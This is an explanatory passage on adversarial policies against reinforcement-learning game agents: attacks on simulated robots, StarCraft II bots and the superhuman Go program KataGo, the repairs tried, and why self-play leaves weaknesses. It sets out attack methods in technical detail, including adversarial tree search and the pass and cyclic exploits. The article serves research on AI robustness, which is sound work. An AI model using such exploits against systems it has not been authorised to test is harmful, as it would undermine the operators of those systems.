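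Both versions of the runner cut the adversary's win rate from 87% to around 10%. The runner trained only against the adversary no longer played well against a normal blocker. The runner trained against both got worse by less, but the normal blocker's win rate still rose from 48% to 57%.

Gleave and colleagues then froze the retrained runners and ran the attack again. The new adversaries won at least as often as the first one had, and they also beat the original runner. But they won differently, by lying on the ground and tripping the runner up. AIhub's *Physically realistic attacks on deep reinforcement learning* (2020) takes this change as a sign that the retrained runners were "meaningfully more robust", but cautions that they may have undiscovered failures.

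This has some merit, since tripping a runner is closer to what a blocker is supposed to do. But the retrained runners were no harder to exploit, as measured by win rate. Gleave and colleagues expected that many rounds of attack and retraining, with a varied population of opponents, would do better. Ordinary self-play had not been enough because of the opponents an agent meets in training.

### Two additions to the training objective

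Xing, Guo and colleagues at Penn State University developed two extensions of the attack. They presented both at the Black Hat security conference in 2020, in *Ruling StarCraft Game Spitefully*, and published them as separate papers the following year. They objected that the original method rewards the adversary for winning but gives it no guidance about where the victim is weak.

Wu and colleagues, at the USENIX Security conference, added a term that rewards the adversary for changing the victim's next action. Leaving out details, the quantity to maximise is

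L_PPO + λ(‖â − a‖ − ‖ô − o‖)

Here L_PPO is the usual PPO objective, and a and o are the victim's next action and observation in a recorded game. The versions with hats are predictions of what they would have been if the adversary had acted differently. The bars denote the sum of the absolute differences between individual numbers. The adversary does best when a small change in the victim's observation produces a large change in its action.

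Training repeats four steps:

1. The adversary plays a batch of games against the frozen victim, and the attacker records the victim's observations and actions.
2. The attacker uses these records to train two more networks. One predicts the victim's next observation, and the other imitates the victim's policy.
3. The attacker uses the imitation to estimate how much the victim's current action depends on the inputs that describe the adversary. The weight λ is higher at moments when it depends on them more.
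4. The adversary's policy is updated to increase the combined objective.

This requires more access than the original attack because the attacker has to know what the victim observes. The attacker already has that information in games where both sides receive the same data, but in StarCraft each player's view is private.

In You Shall Not Pass, the method raised the average win rate from about 50% to about 60%. It reached 50% after 11 million timesteps, while the original needed about 20 million. In a simulated version of Pong, it won 100% of games instead of 90%. Keeping the weight λ constant instead of changing it gave no improvement, and choosing it at random lowered the win rate to about 40%. Using the victim's real network in place of the imitation made almost no difference, so keeping the network's weights secret would have given these victims little protection.

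Wu and colleagues tested only those two games, and their paper has no StarCraft II result. That came from Guo and colleagues, who presented the other method at the ICML machine-learning conference. Their adversary maximises

V_α(s) − V_ν(s)

where V_α(s) is the total reward that the adversary can expect from state s onwards and V_ν(s) is the total that the victim can expect. The attacker estimates both with neural networks that use only the adversary's observations. To train the second one, the attacker must know the rewards the victim earns during play.

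Subtracting the victim's reward from the adversary's matters only when one side's gain is not always the other's loss, as when players also earn rewards for gathering resources. Suppose a win is worth 1 point, a loss −1, and a player can gather up to 3 points of resources. An adversary that gathers all 3 points and loses scores 2, while one that attacks early and wins with 0.5 points of resources scores 1.5, so training on the adversary's score alone favours losing. If the victim also gathers 3 points in the first game and 0.5 in the second, the adversary's score minus the victim's is −2 in the first and 2 in the second, so Guo and colleagues' objective favours winning.

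Guo and colleagues derived an update for this objective that, in theory, never reduces the difference between the two totals. The practical version clips both parts of the objective, as PPO does, and takes about 1.4 times as long to run as the original attack. Its average win rate was higher than the original attack's by 8 percentage points in Kick and Defend, 24 in You Shall Not Pass and 15 in Sumo Humans.

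In Sumo Ants, a game is a draw if a robot falls out of the arena before touching its opponent. The adversary exploited this rule by jumping off at the start. It hardly ever won, but it avoided defeat in about 88% of games.

### The StarCraft II bot

Guo and colleagues' adversary won 98% of its games against a StarCraft II bot, compared with 31% for an adversary trained by the original method. Penn State's press release, *IST researchers exploit vulnerabilities of AI-powered game bots*, called the victim "a world-class AI bot" and mentioned AlphaStar as an example of the technology at risk.

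The victim was an agent that Guo and colleagues had trained themselves with PPO, not AlphaStar. They used a platform that other researchers had built for the TStarBots family of StarCraft bots. The agent played only the Zerg-against-Zerg match-up, on a small map designed for training. Guo's team chose this map because training on a full-sized one had taken the TStarBots team about two days and more than 3,000 processors. At each step the agent chose from 165 prepared commands, each a combination of basic operations, whereas AlphaStar had about 10²⁶ choices.

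The victim won more than 94% of its games against each of the game's built-in bots, which is an easy standard for a StarCraft agent to meet. A version of AlphaStar trained only on human games did about as well against the built-in "elite" bot, though on different maps and with different controls.

The gap between 98% and 31% also exaggerates the value of the new objective. In the main experiment, the original method received a reward that included points for gathering resources and killing enemy units. When Guo and colleagues rewarded only the final result, as in Gleave and colleagues' robot experiments, both methods won about 98% of games. The new objective's advantage was faster training, since it needed about 0.8 million iterations with the detailed reward, while training on the result alone took about 1.6 million.

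An adversary that minimised the victim's reward and ignored its own never won or drew a StarCraft game. The two bases start in different corners of the map, and by the time the adversary found the victim's base, the victim usually had an army strong enough to defend it. The successful adversary first built up its own economy and army, then interfered with the victim's.

Retraining appeared to work better here than it had for the runner. Guo and colleagues retrained the victim on an even mix of games against the adversary and a normal agent. The victim then avoided defeat in 89% of games against the adversary, up from 2%, and its win rate against a normal agent rose from 46% to 83%. Wu and colleagues had retrained their victims on games against the adversary alone. Those victims beat the adversary more than 95% of the time but won only 16% of games against a normal opponent in You Shall Not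 Pass and 41% in Pong.

These figures measure defence against an adversary that the victim has already played against. Gleave and colleagues' retrained runners also did well against a familiar adversary, but they did worse against a new one trained to beat them.

### Whether the adversary is just a better player

An opponent that beats an agent may simply be stronger, as Rerun was when it beat OpenAI Five. One can check by seeing whether the opponent also beats a weak player, as a strong player should.

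In You Shall Not Pass, the blinded runner is clearly a weaker player than the normal runner, since an ordinary blocker beats it 78% of the time. The adversary beats the blinded runner only 1% of the time, so the adversary did not learn how to block runners. Later attacks on superhuman Go programs showed even more plainly that an adversary can win without playing well in general, because the adversary there loses to human amateurs.

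The StarCraft adversary looks much more like a good player. When Guo and colleagues hid it from the victim, the victim still won only 4% of games and drew another 20%. The adversary also avoided defeat in 92% of games against a second agent it had not trained against, close to its 98% against the victim. Guo and colleagues acknowledge that it may win by having a stronger policy rather than by confusing the victim.

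Neither result is conclusive. Any competent opponent ought to beat a StarCraft player who cannot observe the enemy. The second agent was trained by the same method as the victim and may share its weaknesses. Games against the weakest built-in bots would have been more informative, but Guo and colleagues do not appear to have reported any. The retraining result also points towards better play, because a victim that can go from 46% to 83% against a normal agent with some extra training had plenty left to learn about ordinary StarCraft.

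The less successful StarCraft adversary, which won 31% of its games, is the better example of confusing the victim. Blinding the victim raised its win rate against this adversary from 18% to 65%.

A 98% win rate shows that an agent is highly exploitable, whether the opponent wins by playing better or by confusing it. The difference matters to the agent's developer, though not to someone who only wants to win. More training of the usual kind should help against a better player, but it may never expose the agent to the strange positions that an adversary uses to confuse it.

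### Attacks by a neutral third party

All of these adversaries play directly against their victims. In *Neutral Agent-based Adversarial Policy Learning against Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Peng, Zheng and colleagues (2025) instead had the adversary control neutral units, which belong to neither side and can influence the victims only through the environment they share.

Peng and colleagues attacked StarCraft II agents from the StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge, a set of small battles in which each agent controls one unit and there are no bases to build. AlphaStar was again not among the victims. They also attacked simulated self-driving cars by adding other cars to the road. They trained only the neutral agents and kept the policies of all the other agents fixed, which, as in the two-player case, reduces the problem to one for the neutral team alone.

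A neutral unit is not on a side that can win, so it needs another reward. Peng and colleagues assumed that the attacker does not know the victims' rewards and cannot observe the whole game during play. They assigned a weight to each way the victims could fail, such as taking damage or being delayed. A network with memory estimates a reward at every step from what the neutral units can observe. After the game, the attacker learns the result, and training adjusts the network so that its estimates add up to the total for that result.

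| Task | Victims' wins without attack | Victims' wins under attack |
|---|---|---|
| One marine (a basic soldier) against one | 100% | 4% |
| One large walking unit against 30 small, fast ones | 100% | 10% |
| Eight marines against eight | 95% | 8% |
| Mixed teams of ten | 96% | 0% |
| Highway driving | 100% | 12% |
| Driving through an intersection | 72% | 28% |

The reward design mattered a lot in some tasks. In the battle between teams of eight marines, neutral agents trained with the estimated reward cut the victims' win rate by about 80%, compared with 20% for agents trained with an earlier kind of reward.

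Better play cannot explain these results, since the neutral units are not competing, but obstruction might. The reward is for delaying the victims, and a unit or car can do that by getting in the way, without confusing them. Blinding the victims to the neutral units would help distinguish obstruction from confusion, because a blinded victim would still run into an obstacle.

The attack also requires a game that allows a third party. AlphaStar's ladder matches had two players and OpenAI Five's matches had two teams, so an attacker would have had to change the game's setup to try it on either system.

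Retraining the victims had the familiar drawback of making them play worse when they were not under attack. In one StarCraft battle, it raised their win rate under attack from 0% to 80% but lowered their win rate without an attack from 95% to 35%. Peng and colleagues also tried PATROL, a defence designed for two-player games, in the battle between single marines. The victim won 82% of games under attack, but only 38% after they changed the number of neutral units and retrained those units.

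## The attacks on superhuman Go programs and the attempts to repair them

Most of the victims in these early experiments were mediocre players, and a much stronger agent might not have had such weaknesses. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, tested this on KataGo, the strongest Go program available to the public. An adversary beat KataGo in 97% of games, even though KataGo plays far better than any human and, unlike AlphaStar and OpenAI Five, looks ahead before each move.

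### The rules of Go that the attacks use

In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on the intersections of a grid, usually 19 by 19. Stones of one colour that touch along the lines form a group, and the empty points next to a group are its liberties. A player who fills a group's last liberty captures the group and removes it from the board. Stones that are not captured stay where they were placed.

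A player may pass instead of placing a stone, and the game ends when both players pass in a row. Under the computer rules that Wang and colleagues used, each side scores one point for every stone it has on the board and every empty intersection that only its stones surround. White gets 6.5 extra points for moving second. The superko rule forbids any move that would recreate an earlier board position.

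People usually stop playing sooner than these rules require. If a few black stones inside White's territory have no chance of surviving, human players agree that they are dead and remove them before counting. The computer rules remove them only if White's surrounding stones would be safe even if White passed on every turn. Otherwise White has to capture the black stones or lose the points for the empty area they touch.

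### How KataGo chooses a move

KataGo's network takes in the board and the recent moves, and produces a policy and a value, which is an estimate of the chance of winning. Wang and colleagues estimate that the program plays like a weak professional when it picks moves from the policy alone.

Normally KataGo searches first. It builds a tree of possible continuations and adds one position to the tree per visit. To decide which continuation to extend, it starts from the current position and keeps stepping to the move c with the highest

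V(c) + α · P(c) · √N / (1 + n(c))

Here V(c) is the average win estimate over the positions examined so far after c, and P(c) is the policy's probability for c. N is the number of positions examined beyond the current one, n(c) is how many of those came from playing c, and α is a constant. The first term favours moves that have turned out well, and the second favours promising moves that the search has explored less.

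Suppose α is 1 and the search has examined 100 positions. Move A has an average of 0.60, a policy probability of 0.5 and 60 of the visits, so its score is about 0.68. Move B has an average of 0.55, a policy probability of 0.3 and only 10 visits, so its score is about 0.82 and the search extends B next. On the opponent's turns in the tree, the search instead follows the move that looks worst for KataGo. When the search ends, KataGo usually plays the move with the most visits.

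By Wang and colleagues' estimate, KataGo is superhuman from about 128 visits a move. Most of their experiments gave it far more.

### A search that predicts the victim's mistakes

Wang and colleagues trained their adversary much as KataGo was trained, except that the adversary played a frozen copy of KataGo instead of itself. They could run KataGo's network on any position and read its output, but they did not use its weights. They call this grey-box access, and anyone who downloads KataGo has it.

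Ordinary search is poor at finding traps because it assumes that the opponent will play the best reply. Suppose a trap has one refutation, and KataGo's policy gives that refutation a probability of 10% and a losing blunder 90%. An ordinary search would soon concentrate on the refutation and rate the trap as a bad move.

Wang and colleagues' version, adversarial tree search, uses the formula above only on the adversary's turns. On the victim's turns, it samples a move from the victim's own policy, so in this example it follows the blunder nine times out of ten and rates the trap highly.

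This model of the victim is exact only if the victim plays without search. A second version runs the victim's full search at each of the victim's turns in the tree, which is more accurate but multiplies the computation by the victim's number of visits. Against a victim with 4,096 visits, an adversary with 600 visits would examine roughly 2.5 million positions per move.

A compromise that takes less compute is to model the victim with a small amount of search. Wang and colleagues examined five games that the adversary had lost from winning positions against KataGo with a million visits. When the modelled victim had 10 visits, the adversary found the right move in two of the games, and with 100,000 visits it found the right move in all five.

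The adversary's network started from random weights and was small, with 6 blocks of layers compared with KataGo's 40. A random player would lose every game to a superhuman one, so training began against early versions of KataGo. Each time the adversary's win rate passed a threshold, it moved on to a stronger version or one that used more search.

### The pass attack

Wang and colleagues' first adversary won 1,047 of 1,048 games against KataGo playing without search. It claimed one corner of the board and scattered stones through the large area that KataGo controlled, where a human player would have called them dead. KataGo then passed, and the adversary ended the game by passing too. The adversary scored its corner, but KataGo got no points for the empty areas that the scattered stones touched.

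In a sample of 250 games, KataGo passed and lost in 247. After its last move, its estimated chance of winning was always above 99.5%, and its predicted margin of victory was about 134 points on average. The games ended one move later, with KataGo losing by about 86 points.

KataGo's pass was a mistake under the scoring rules in use, which were among those it had trained on. Some people objected that it had merely followed human custom, since a person might well pass in such a position, but Wang and colleagues had switched off its optional features for human-style play.

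Training the attack took 20.4 days on one V100 graphics processor, or 0.13% of the compute used to train KataGo. The attack was easy to stop by having KataGo search more. At 8 visits per move, the adversary's win rate fell to 15%, although the more accurate model of the victim raised it back to 88%. Neither version worked at 32 or more visits.

Wang and colleagues also wrote a rule that stops KataGo from passing while it has a legal move outside its own permanently safe territory. The adversary then lost every game, but the rule created a new weakness. Go has local standoffs, known as seki, in which whoever moves first loses stones, and a program that cannot pass eventually has to move first. Another adversary learned to set up these standoffs, and it beat only the version of KataGo with the rule.

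### The cyclic attack

Wang and colleagues then trained a new adversary against the version that could not pass early. This one won by capturing a large ring of KataGo's stones, which they call a cyclic group. A Go expert on the team went through a typical game, in which the adversary played White and KataGo had 1,600 visits:

1. The adversary opened with poor moves. Before move 10, KataGo estimated its own chance of winning at over 90%.
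2. At move 20, the adversary began to build a small square group in one quarter of the board, which by normal standards was dead. Elsewhere it played near the edges and let KataGo dominate the centre.
3. From move 74, it began to use the "dead" stones as part of an encirclement. KataGo's stones around them joined up into a ring, and over more than 100 moves the adversary surrounded the ring from outside.
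4. At move 189, it closed the trap. Until then KataGo could have saved the ring with a simple move that someone who had played for a few months might find.
5. The game went on for another 109 moves, but KataGo had no way back.

In games like this, KataGo usually estimates its chance of winning at over 99% until shortly before its ring is captured, often until one move before.

The attack also works when KataGo may pass freely, and these are the results against that version:

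| KataGo's visits per move | Adversary's wins | Games |
|---|---|---|
| No search | 100% | 1,000 |
| 4,096 | 97.3% | 1,000 |
| 1 million | 82% | 50 |
| 10 million | 72% | 50 |

The adversary used 600 visits throughout, and giving it more did not help. Ten million visits take over an hour per move even on high-end consumer hardware, so nobody could use that much search in normal play.

*Approximate exploitability* had earlier reported a similar attack on a replica of AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for Go and other board games. The attack won 65% of games against the replica at 800 visits. Wang and colleagues estimate that this replica was somewhere between a top-300 human player and slightly superhuman. KataGo with thousands of visits is clearly superhuman.

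Training the cyclic adversary took 2,223 V100 days, or 14% of KataGo's training compute. This would take about six years on a single V100, so a lone hobbyist could not easily have repeated it. Much of that compute went to playing against victims that used a lot of search. An earlier version of the adversary, trained with 7.6% of KataGo's compute, already won 94% of games against the version of KataGo that could not pass early, with KataGo searching at 4,096 visits.

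The adversary first won by capturing large groups with few liberties, a plan that failed against KataGo with search. It settled on rings about halfway through training. Meanwhile, its win rate against an early, much weaker version of KataGo fell. Wang and colleagues suspect that the weak version made many needless defensive moves, as human beginners do, and that some of these happened to save its stones.

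### Why a ring confuses the network

David Wu, who created KataGo, suspects that the network counts a ring's liberties more than once. Information about a group spreads through the network from each point to its neighbours. In a ring, it can travel all the way round, and nothing marks the place where it started. If a ring has four liberties and the network counts them twice, the group appears to have eight and to need no defence.

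Wang and colleagues compared pairs of positions that differed by only a stone or two. One position had a complete ring and the other had a ring with a gap, but the best move and the safety of every group were the same in both. Many versions of KataGo evaluated the two positions very differently. The ring shape therefore causes the error, though this test does not show whether double counting is the reason.

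The comparison also hinted that the error may arise in the 26th layer, where a few of the network's 256 channels responded very differently to rings and broken rings. The same channels changed most after KataGo's developers trained it against the attack.

### How much search helps

An unlimited search would play Go perfectly, so more visits must help eventually. To measure how much they help in practice, the team's expert took ten games that KataGo had lost and found its last chance to win in each. KataGo had missed all ten chances with 1,600 visits, but with 500,000 it found a winning move in eight of them.

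The adversary partly made up for this during training by learning to set traps that took longer to close against victims with more search. The average distance between KataGo's decisive mistake and the capture rose from 6.4 moves to 8.4. Wang and colleagues also tested KataGo with a billion visits on five positions from games it had lost with a million, and it chose a losing move in all five.

Search therefore helps, but it would take far too much computation to be a complete defence. It can also only examine the continuations that the network steers it towards, so if the network rates the ring as safe, the search is unlikely to explore moves that would rescue it.

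### Other programs, an unaided human and a beginner

The cyclic adversary had trained only against KataGo, and its search predicted KataGo's moves even when the opponent was a different program. It still won 8 of 132 games against Leela Zero and 5 of 142 against ELF OpenGo, two other superhuman programs. These win rates are low, but even the best human players almost never beat such programs.

People have used the idea more successfully. Kellin Pelrine, the Go expert on the team, studied the adversary's games and learned to carry out the attack without a computer's help. He won 14 of 15 games against JBXKata005, then the strongest program available on the KGS Go server. He also beat KataGo and Leela Zero, each playing with 100,000 visits.

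Pelrine even won after giving JBXKata005 nine handicap stones, which are extra stones placed on the board before the game. A human professional with this advantage would almost never lose to anyone. Other players have since used the attack against ELF OpenGo, Leela Zero, Sai and FineArt.

These wins show that an attacker needs far less access to the target program. Pelrine beat JBXKata005 without having its weights, querying its network, or playing thousands of practice games against it. An attacker could train an adversary against a program that is free to download, learn the trick from it, and use it against a private program.

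The adversary is otherwise a poor player. One member of the team, a Go novice, beat it by 36.5 points as Black and by 65.5 as White. Wang and colleagues also let the public play against it on KGS for a month. After more than 2,300 games, its rank was about 17 kyu, a novice's level.

The adversary's search modeled its human opponents as KataGo, so it predicted blunders they did not make. Wang and colleagues doubt that a more accurate model of the humans would have made much difference, since the attack transfers poorly even between different versions of KataGo.

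The adversary beats KataGo but loses to a beginner, while KataGo beats every beginner. Better play therefore cannot explain its wins over KataGo, though it might explain the StarCraft adversary's wins.

### Training KataGo on positions from the attack

In December 2022, David Wu began training KataGo against the attack. Wu picked positions by hand from the adversary's games, and about 0.08% of KataGo's practice games against itself started from one of them. Wu kept the share this small to preserve KataGo's strength in normal games.

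By May 2023 the original adversary won none of 400 games against the new KataGo at 1,600 visits. Wang and colleagues then trained the adversary for another 1,155 V100 days against the repaired networks. The retrained adversary won 47% of games at 4,096 visits and 7 out of 40 at 100,000. It still captured a ring, but now built it near the middle of one side of the board instead of in a corner. The retraining also lowered its win rate against the old KataGo from 97% to 56%.

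Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2025), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, examined whether longer training of this kind would be enough. They also built two defences of their own, one based on repeated rounds of attack and retraining and one on a different type of network. They then trained new adversaries against each defended program:

| Defended program | Attack | Program's visits per move | Adversary's wins |
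|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, December 2023 | Gift | 512 | 91% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | Cyclic | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | Cyclic, with a larger ring | 65,536 | 56% |
| After nine rounds of retraining | Cyclic, from the ninth round | 65,536 | 42% |
| After nine rounds of retraining | Cyclic, trained separately | 512 | 81% |
| After nine rounds of retraining | Cyclic, trained separately | 4,096 | 4% |
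| Vision transformer | Cyclic | 65,536 | 78% |

The two KataGo networks had trained against the attack for more than twice as long as the May 2023 network. Online players had also found new kinds of ring, and Wu added them to the training, so the share of practice games that began from positions with these rings had grown to a few tenths of a percent.

The gift attack is the only one in the table that does not use a ring. Tseng and colleagues trained the gift adversary starting from an early version of the original adversary that had not yet learned the cyclic attack, to make it more likely to find a different one. Its training used only 6% as much compute as KataGo's.

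The adversary arranges its stones so that KataGo adds a second stone next to one that is already in danger. The adversary captures both with a single stone. KataGo needs to recapture that stone but can't, because this would recreate an earlier position, which superko forbids. KataGo loses two stones and gains nothing, and a dead group of the adversary's becomes alive again.

This mistake is odd, because KataGo had trained under superko and its network receives an input that marks the moves superko forbids. Giving up the stones would not have helped KataGo under other rules either. More search protects against the gift attack better than against the cyclic attack.

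In February 2024 Wu added positions from both new attacks to KataGo's training. Tseng and colleagues then adapted their cyclic adversary again, and it beat the May 2024 network with a bigger, more oblong ring.

### Nine rounds of attack and retraining

Training on a fixed list of positions leaves the attacker free to look for something that is not on the list. Tseng and colleagues' second defence was meant to shorten the attacker's options by repeating the contest. They took the original KataGo and the original cyclic adversary and alternated between two steps:

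1. Continue training the victim, with 18% of its games against a frozen copy of the latest adversary and the rest against itself, until its win rate stops rising.
2. Freeze the new victim and continue training the adversary until it wins most of its games at a chosen number of visits, or until it has used up its compute budget.

The victim trained on far more adversarial games than KataGo did in its official training. Tseng and colleagues cared more about robustness, so they were willing to lose some strength in ordinary play.

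Within each round, the victim playing at 256 visits soon beat the latest adversary more than 95% of the time, and it could still beat the earlier ones. Its win rate rarely reached 100%, however, even though the adversaries were very weak players. The ninth adversary then beat the final victim with another variation on the ring, after using about a quarter as much compute in total as the victim.

The adversaries mostly varied the ring's size and position and the shape of the stones inside it. A person can defend against one version about as easily as another, but the victim seems to have learned each version separately, without learning what they have in common.

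A real attacker would not have taken part in the nine rounds, so Tseng and colleagues trained another adversary directly against the final victim, without access to the victims from the earlier rounds. They again started from the early version that did not yet use rings, and used less than 5% of the final victim's training compute. The adversary still learned a cyclic attack, which was very effective at 512 visits but almost useless at 4,096.

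The nine rounds therefore provided some protection, since the original KataGo lost nearly every game to the original adversary at 4,096 visits. But the results against the ninth-round adversary show that more search does not always prevent the victim from losing.

Finding the attacks took 18 times as much compute as training against them. Defending against a known attack takes little compute, so Tseng and colleagues suggest looking for faster ways to generate varied attacks. They also suggest finding training methods that let a victim learn more from each attack.

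### A different kind of network

KataGo, ELF OpenGo and Leela Zero are all vulnerable, and all three use convolutional networks, in which each layer combines information from neighbouring points on the board. This design fits Wu's explanation, because such a network may learn to judge whether a group is safe by a local method that fails on a large ring.

A vision transformer can relate distant parts of the board directly. Tseng and colleagues trained one with 16 layers through self-play, using 563 V100 GPU-days. It was weaker than a convolutional network given the same amount of computation. They estimate that it reached the level of top human players at 32,768 visits, and it won two of three games against professionals.

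The original cyclic adversary, which had never played against a transformer, won 2.5% of games against the transformer at 512 visits. After more training, the adversary won most games even at 65,536 visits. The transformer also misjudged rings on boards as small as 11 by 11, where rings cannot be very large.

The weakness therefore does not require a convolutional design. Convolution may still contribute to it in KataGo's case, and Tseng and colleagues allow that a much deeper transformer or some other design might do better. They also mention a hybrid of convolution and transformer that other researchers had tested. It resisted a set of cyclic positions better than a convolutional network of similar size, but not completely.

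Tseng and colleagues consider self-play the most likely remaining cause, because all of these programs learned that way. They had hoped for a program that would not make game-losing blunders a human would avoid, but none of the three defences produced one. A human expert could carry out several of the new attacks by hand, including the one on the transformer.

### Newer networks and the match against Shin Jin-seo

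The newest KataGo network in these experiments dates from May 2024. There appears to be no published test of the attacks on networks from 2025 or 2026, so it is unknown whether they still have the weakness. KataGo had by then received several rounds of repairs, each of which stopped the known attacks but not the next variation. This history makes it risky to assume that later training has solved the problem, but it is not evidence that a current network would lose.

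Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked player, beat KataGo two games to one in a well-publicised match in July 2026, but this does not settle the question either. PC Gamer's *Go grandmaster becomes first human to win series against advanced AI engine* called Shin the first human to defeat KataGo, which is wrong because Pelrine had done so by 2023. The Korean reporter 천 (2026), in *'인류 대표' 신진서, 2점으로 AI 뛰어넘었다…혈투 끝에 4집반승*, more carefully described Shin's victory as the first win in an official game and noted that he had a two-stone handicap.

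The handicap was worth about 17 points, according to 羊城晚报's *韩国棋手申真谞九段，力克人工智能KataGo！* (2026), a Chinese newspaper report on the second game. Shin lost the first game, then won the second by 4.5 points and the third by 11.5. Both margins were smaller than the handicap, so KataGo gained ground even in the games it lost.

The time limits also favoured Shin, who had five hours per game. KataGo had 20 seconds a move and could not calculate during Shin's turns.

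Shin planned to keep his lead rather than set a trap. In the second game he chose an opening that settled a large part of the board early and left KataGo less room to catch up. 观察者网's *受让两子，世界排名第一韩国棋手赢了AI* (2026), a Chinese report drawing on the Korean news agency Yonhap, describes a final game without fierce fighting, which matched Shin's stated plan to avoid battles and secure territory.

None of these reports mentions a ring of captured stones or any other known exploit. The match tested how well the best human can play with a two-stone advantage, whereas Pelrine had beaten a KataGo program after giving it a nine-stone advantage. Shin does not seem to have tried the cyclic attack, so the result cannot show whether that attack would still have worked.

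## Why self-play leaves weaknesses, and training against exploiters

KataGo, OpenAI Five and AlphaStar learned mostly by playing against themselves. Game theory describes an ideal version of this training that ends with a strategy no opponent can exploit. Real training falls short of the ideal in several ways, and DeepMind designed AlphaStar's league to correct some of them.

### Why nobody can exploit a Nash equilibrium

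Two strategies form a Nash equilibrium if each is a best response to the other, so neither player can score more by changing strategy alone.

In a two-player zero-sum game, where one side's gain is always the other's loss, an equilibrium strategy also protects its player against every other opponent. Suppose σ₁* and σ₂* form an equilibrium. Because σ₂* is a best response to σ₁*, no opponent can earn more against σ₁* than σ₂* does, and σ₂* earns v₂, the second player's score under perfect play. The exploitability of σ₁* is therefore

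ε(σ₁*) = b₂(σ₁*) − v₂ = v₂ − v₂ = 0

In rock-paper-scissors, the equilibrium strategy is to choose each move at random with equal probability, and an opponent who knows this still can't gain an advantage. But the strategy only breaks even on average against a person who always plays rock, while playing paper would win every game.

The same reasoning applies to Go, two-player StarCraft, and Dota 2 (if each team counts as one player), but the equilibrium is hard to find.

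### How fictitious play finds one

Fictitious play, which George Brown described in 1951, is one way to find an equilibrium. The player keeps a pool of every strategy it has used. In each round it works out the best response to an opponent who picks from the pool at random, then adds that response to the pool.

Here is a run of rock-paper-scissors that starts with rock. When two moves are equally good, the player takes the one it did not play in the previous round.

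| Round | Move added | Rocks, papers and scissors in the pool | Most an opponent can earn per game against the pool |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Rock | 1, 0, 0 | 1 |
| 2 | Paper | 1, 1, 0 | 0.5 |
| 3 | Paper | 1, 2, 0 | 0.33 |
| 4 | Scissors | 1, 2, 1 | 0.25 |
| 6 | Scissors | 1, 2, 3 | 0.17 |
| 9 | Rock | 4, 2, 3 | 0.11 |
| 12 | Paper | 4, 5, 3 | 0.08 |

After n rounds, the pool's exploitability in this run is 1/n. If the pool contains too much of one move, the best response beats that move and then joins the pool, which brings the average back towards balance. Each new move is a smaller share of the pool than the last, so the swings shrink. Vinyals and colleagues note that the mixture converges to a Nash equilibrium in any two-player zero-sum game.

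This result applies to the pool as a whole, but the latest response in the table is always a single move, so an opponent who knows that move can beat it every time.

### Where practical self-play falls short

The simplest kind of self-play trains an agent only against its latest version. In rock-paper-scissors, such an agent can switch from rock to paper, then to scissors, then back to rock. Each version beats the one before it, but the agent never gets any harder to exploit.

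StarCraft has many such cycles. Across AlphaStar's league, Vinyals and colleagues counted around 3 million trios in which A beat B, B beat C and C beat A, each in at least 70% of games. Nearly all included at least one exploiter, and only about 200 consisted entirely of main agents.

A related problem is **forgetting**, where an agent loses to a version of itself that it used to beat. Vinyals and colleagues compared four ways to choose training opponents, using one map, one match-up and 10 billion steps of training. They rated the agents on the Elo scale, where a higher rating means a stronger player and a bot that never acts is rated 0.

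| Training opponents | Elo | Lowest win rate against a past version, averaged over training |
|---|---|---|
| Latest version only | 1,519 | 46% |
| All past versions equally | 1,143 | 69% |
| Past versions, more often the difficult ones | 1,273 | 70% |
| An even mix of the first and third methods | 1,540 | 71% |

Training against all past versions equally often is the closest to fictitious play, yet it produced the weakest agent. It wastes many games on opponents that the agent already beats almost every time. This is a problem because a real training run, unlike fictitious play, has a limited number of games.

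Fictitious play also assumes that the player can find an exact best response, even if it is a strategy nobody has tried. A reinforcement learning agent has to try a strategy before it can get better at it. For example, if a StarCraft agent that fights well with ground units builds a few aircraft and uses them clumsily, it will lose more often, so training discourages aircraft before the agent can learn to use them well.

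DeepMind relied on human games to get around this. In the same simplified setting, agents trained without human data reached an Elo of 149, below the game's "very easy" bot at 418. Agents that started from human play, stayed close to it and received rewards for following human build orders reached 1,540.

Self-play can also leave an agent bad at evaluating positions that neither side steers the game into during training. Copies of KataGo rarely had a reason to let their opponent build a huge ring of stones, so misjudging one rarely lost them games. Similarly, the 2017 Dota 2 bot had not learned to handle an early magic wand because it had never faced one.

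Finally, developers usually release one network rather than a pool. The guarantee for the pool does not apply to that network, even though it can vary its play by sampling its actions.

### The three kinds of agent in AlphaStar's league

AlphaStar's league trained twelve agents at the same time for 44 days. Each of the game's three races had one main agent, one main exploiter and two league exploiters. During training, the system regularly saved frozen copies of the agents, called players, for a total of almost 900. Only the main agents later played on the public ladder.

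| | Main agent | Main exploiter | League exploiter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task | Beat everyone | Find weaknesses in the current main agents | Find weaknesses that the whole league shares |
| Opponents | 35% current main agents, 50% all past players, 15% past main agents it can no longer beat and past main exploiters | Current main agents, with some games against their past versions if it wins less than 20% | All past players |
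| When the system saves a copy | Every 2 billion steps | When it beats all three main agents in over 70% of games, or after 4 billion steps | When it beats every player in over 70% of games, or after 2 billion steps |
| Reset after a copy | Never | Always | 25% of the time |

Resetting an exploiter returns it to the network trained only on human games, so it can search for a different weakness instead of refining its last strategy. Its copies are useful as long as they beat the main agents in some new way, so it does not have to be a good all-round player.

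The main agents then train against those copies. AlphaStar faced exploiters throughout its reinforcement learning, whereas the researchers in Go began with a finished program, then repeatedly attacked and retrained it.

### Choosing opponents by difficulty

AlphaStar's main agents met past players more often if they had trouble beating them. The probability of playing opponent B was

P(B) = (1 − w_B)^p / Σ_C (1 − w_C)^p

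where w_B is the agent's win rate against B and the sum runs over all the candidates C. The exponent p is a positive number that controls how strongly the choice favours difficult opponents.

Suppose the agent beats three past opponents 90%, 60% and 20% of the time. With p = 1, their weights are 0.1, 0.4 and 0.8. Dividing each weight by the total, 1.3, gives the probabilities in the third column below.

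| Win rate against the opponent | Equal choice | (1 − w), p = 1 | (1 − w)², p = 2 | w(1 − w) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 33.3% | 7.7% | 1.2% | 18.4% |
| 60% | 33.3% | 30.8% | 19.8% | 49.0% |
| 20% | 33.3% | 61.5% | 79.0% | 32.7% |

The last column uses another weighting from the league, which favours opponents about as strong as the agent. Main exploiters used it when they were losing badly, and main agents used it when they were struggling, because an agent learns little from losing every game.

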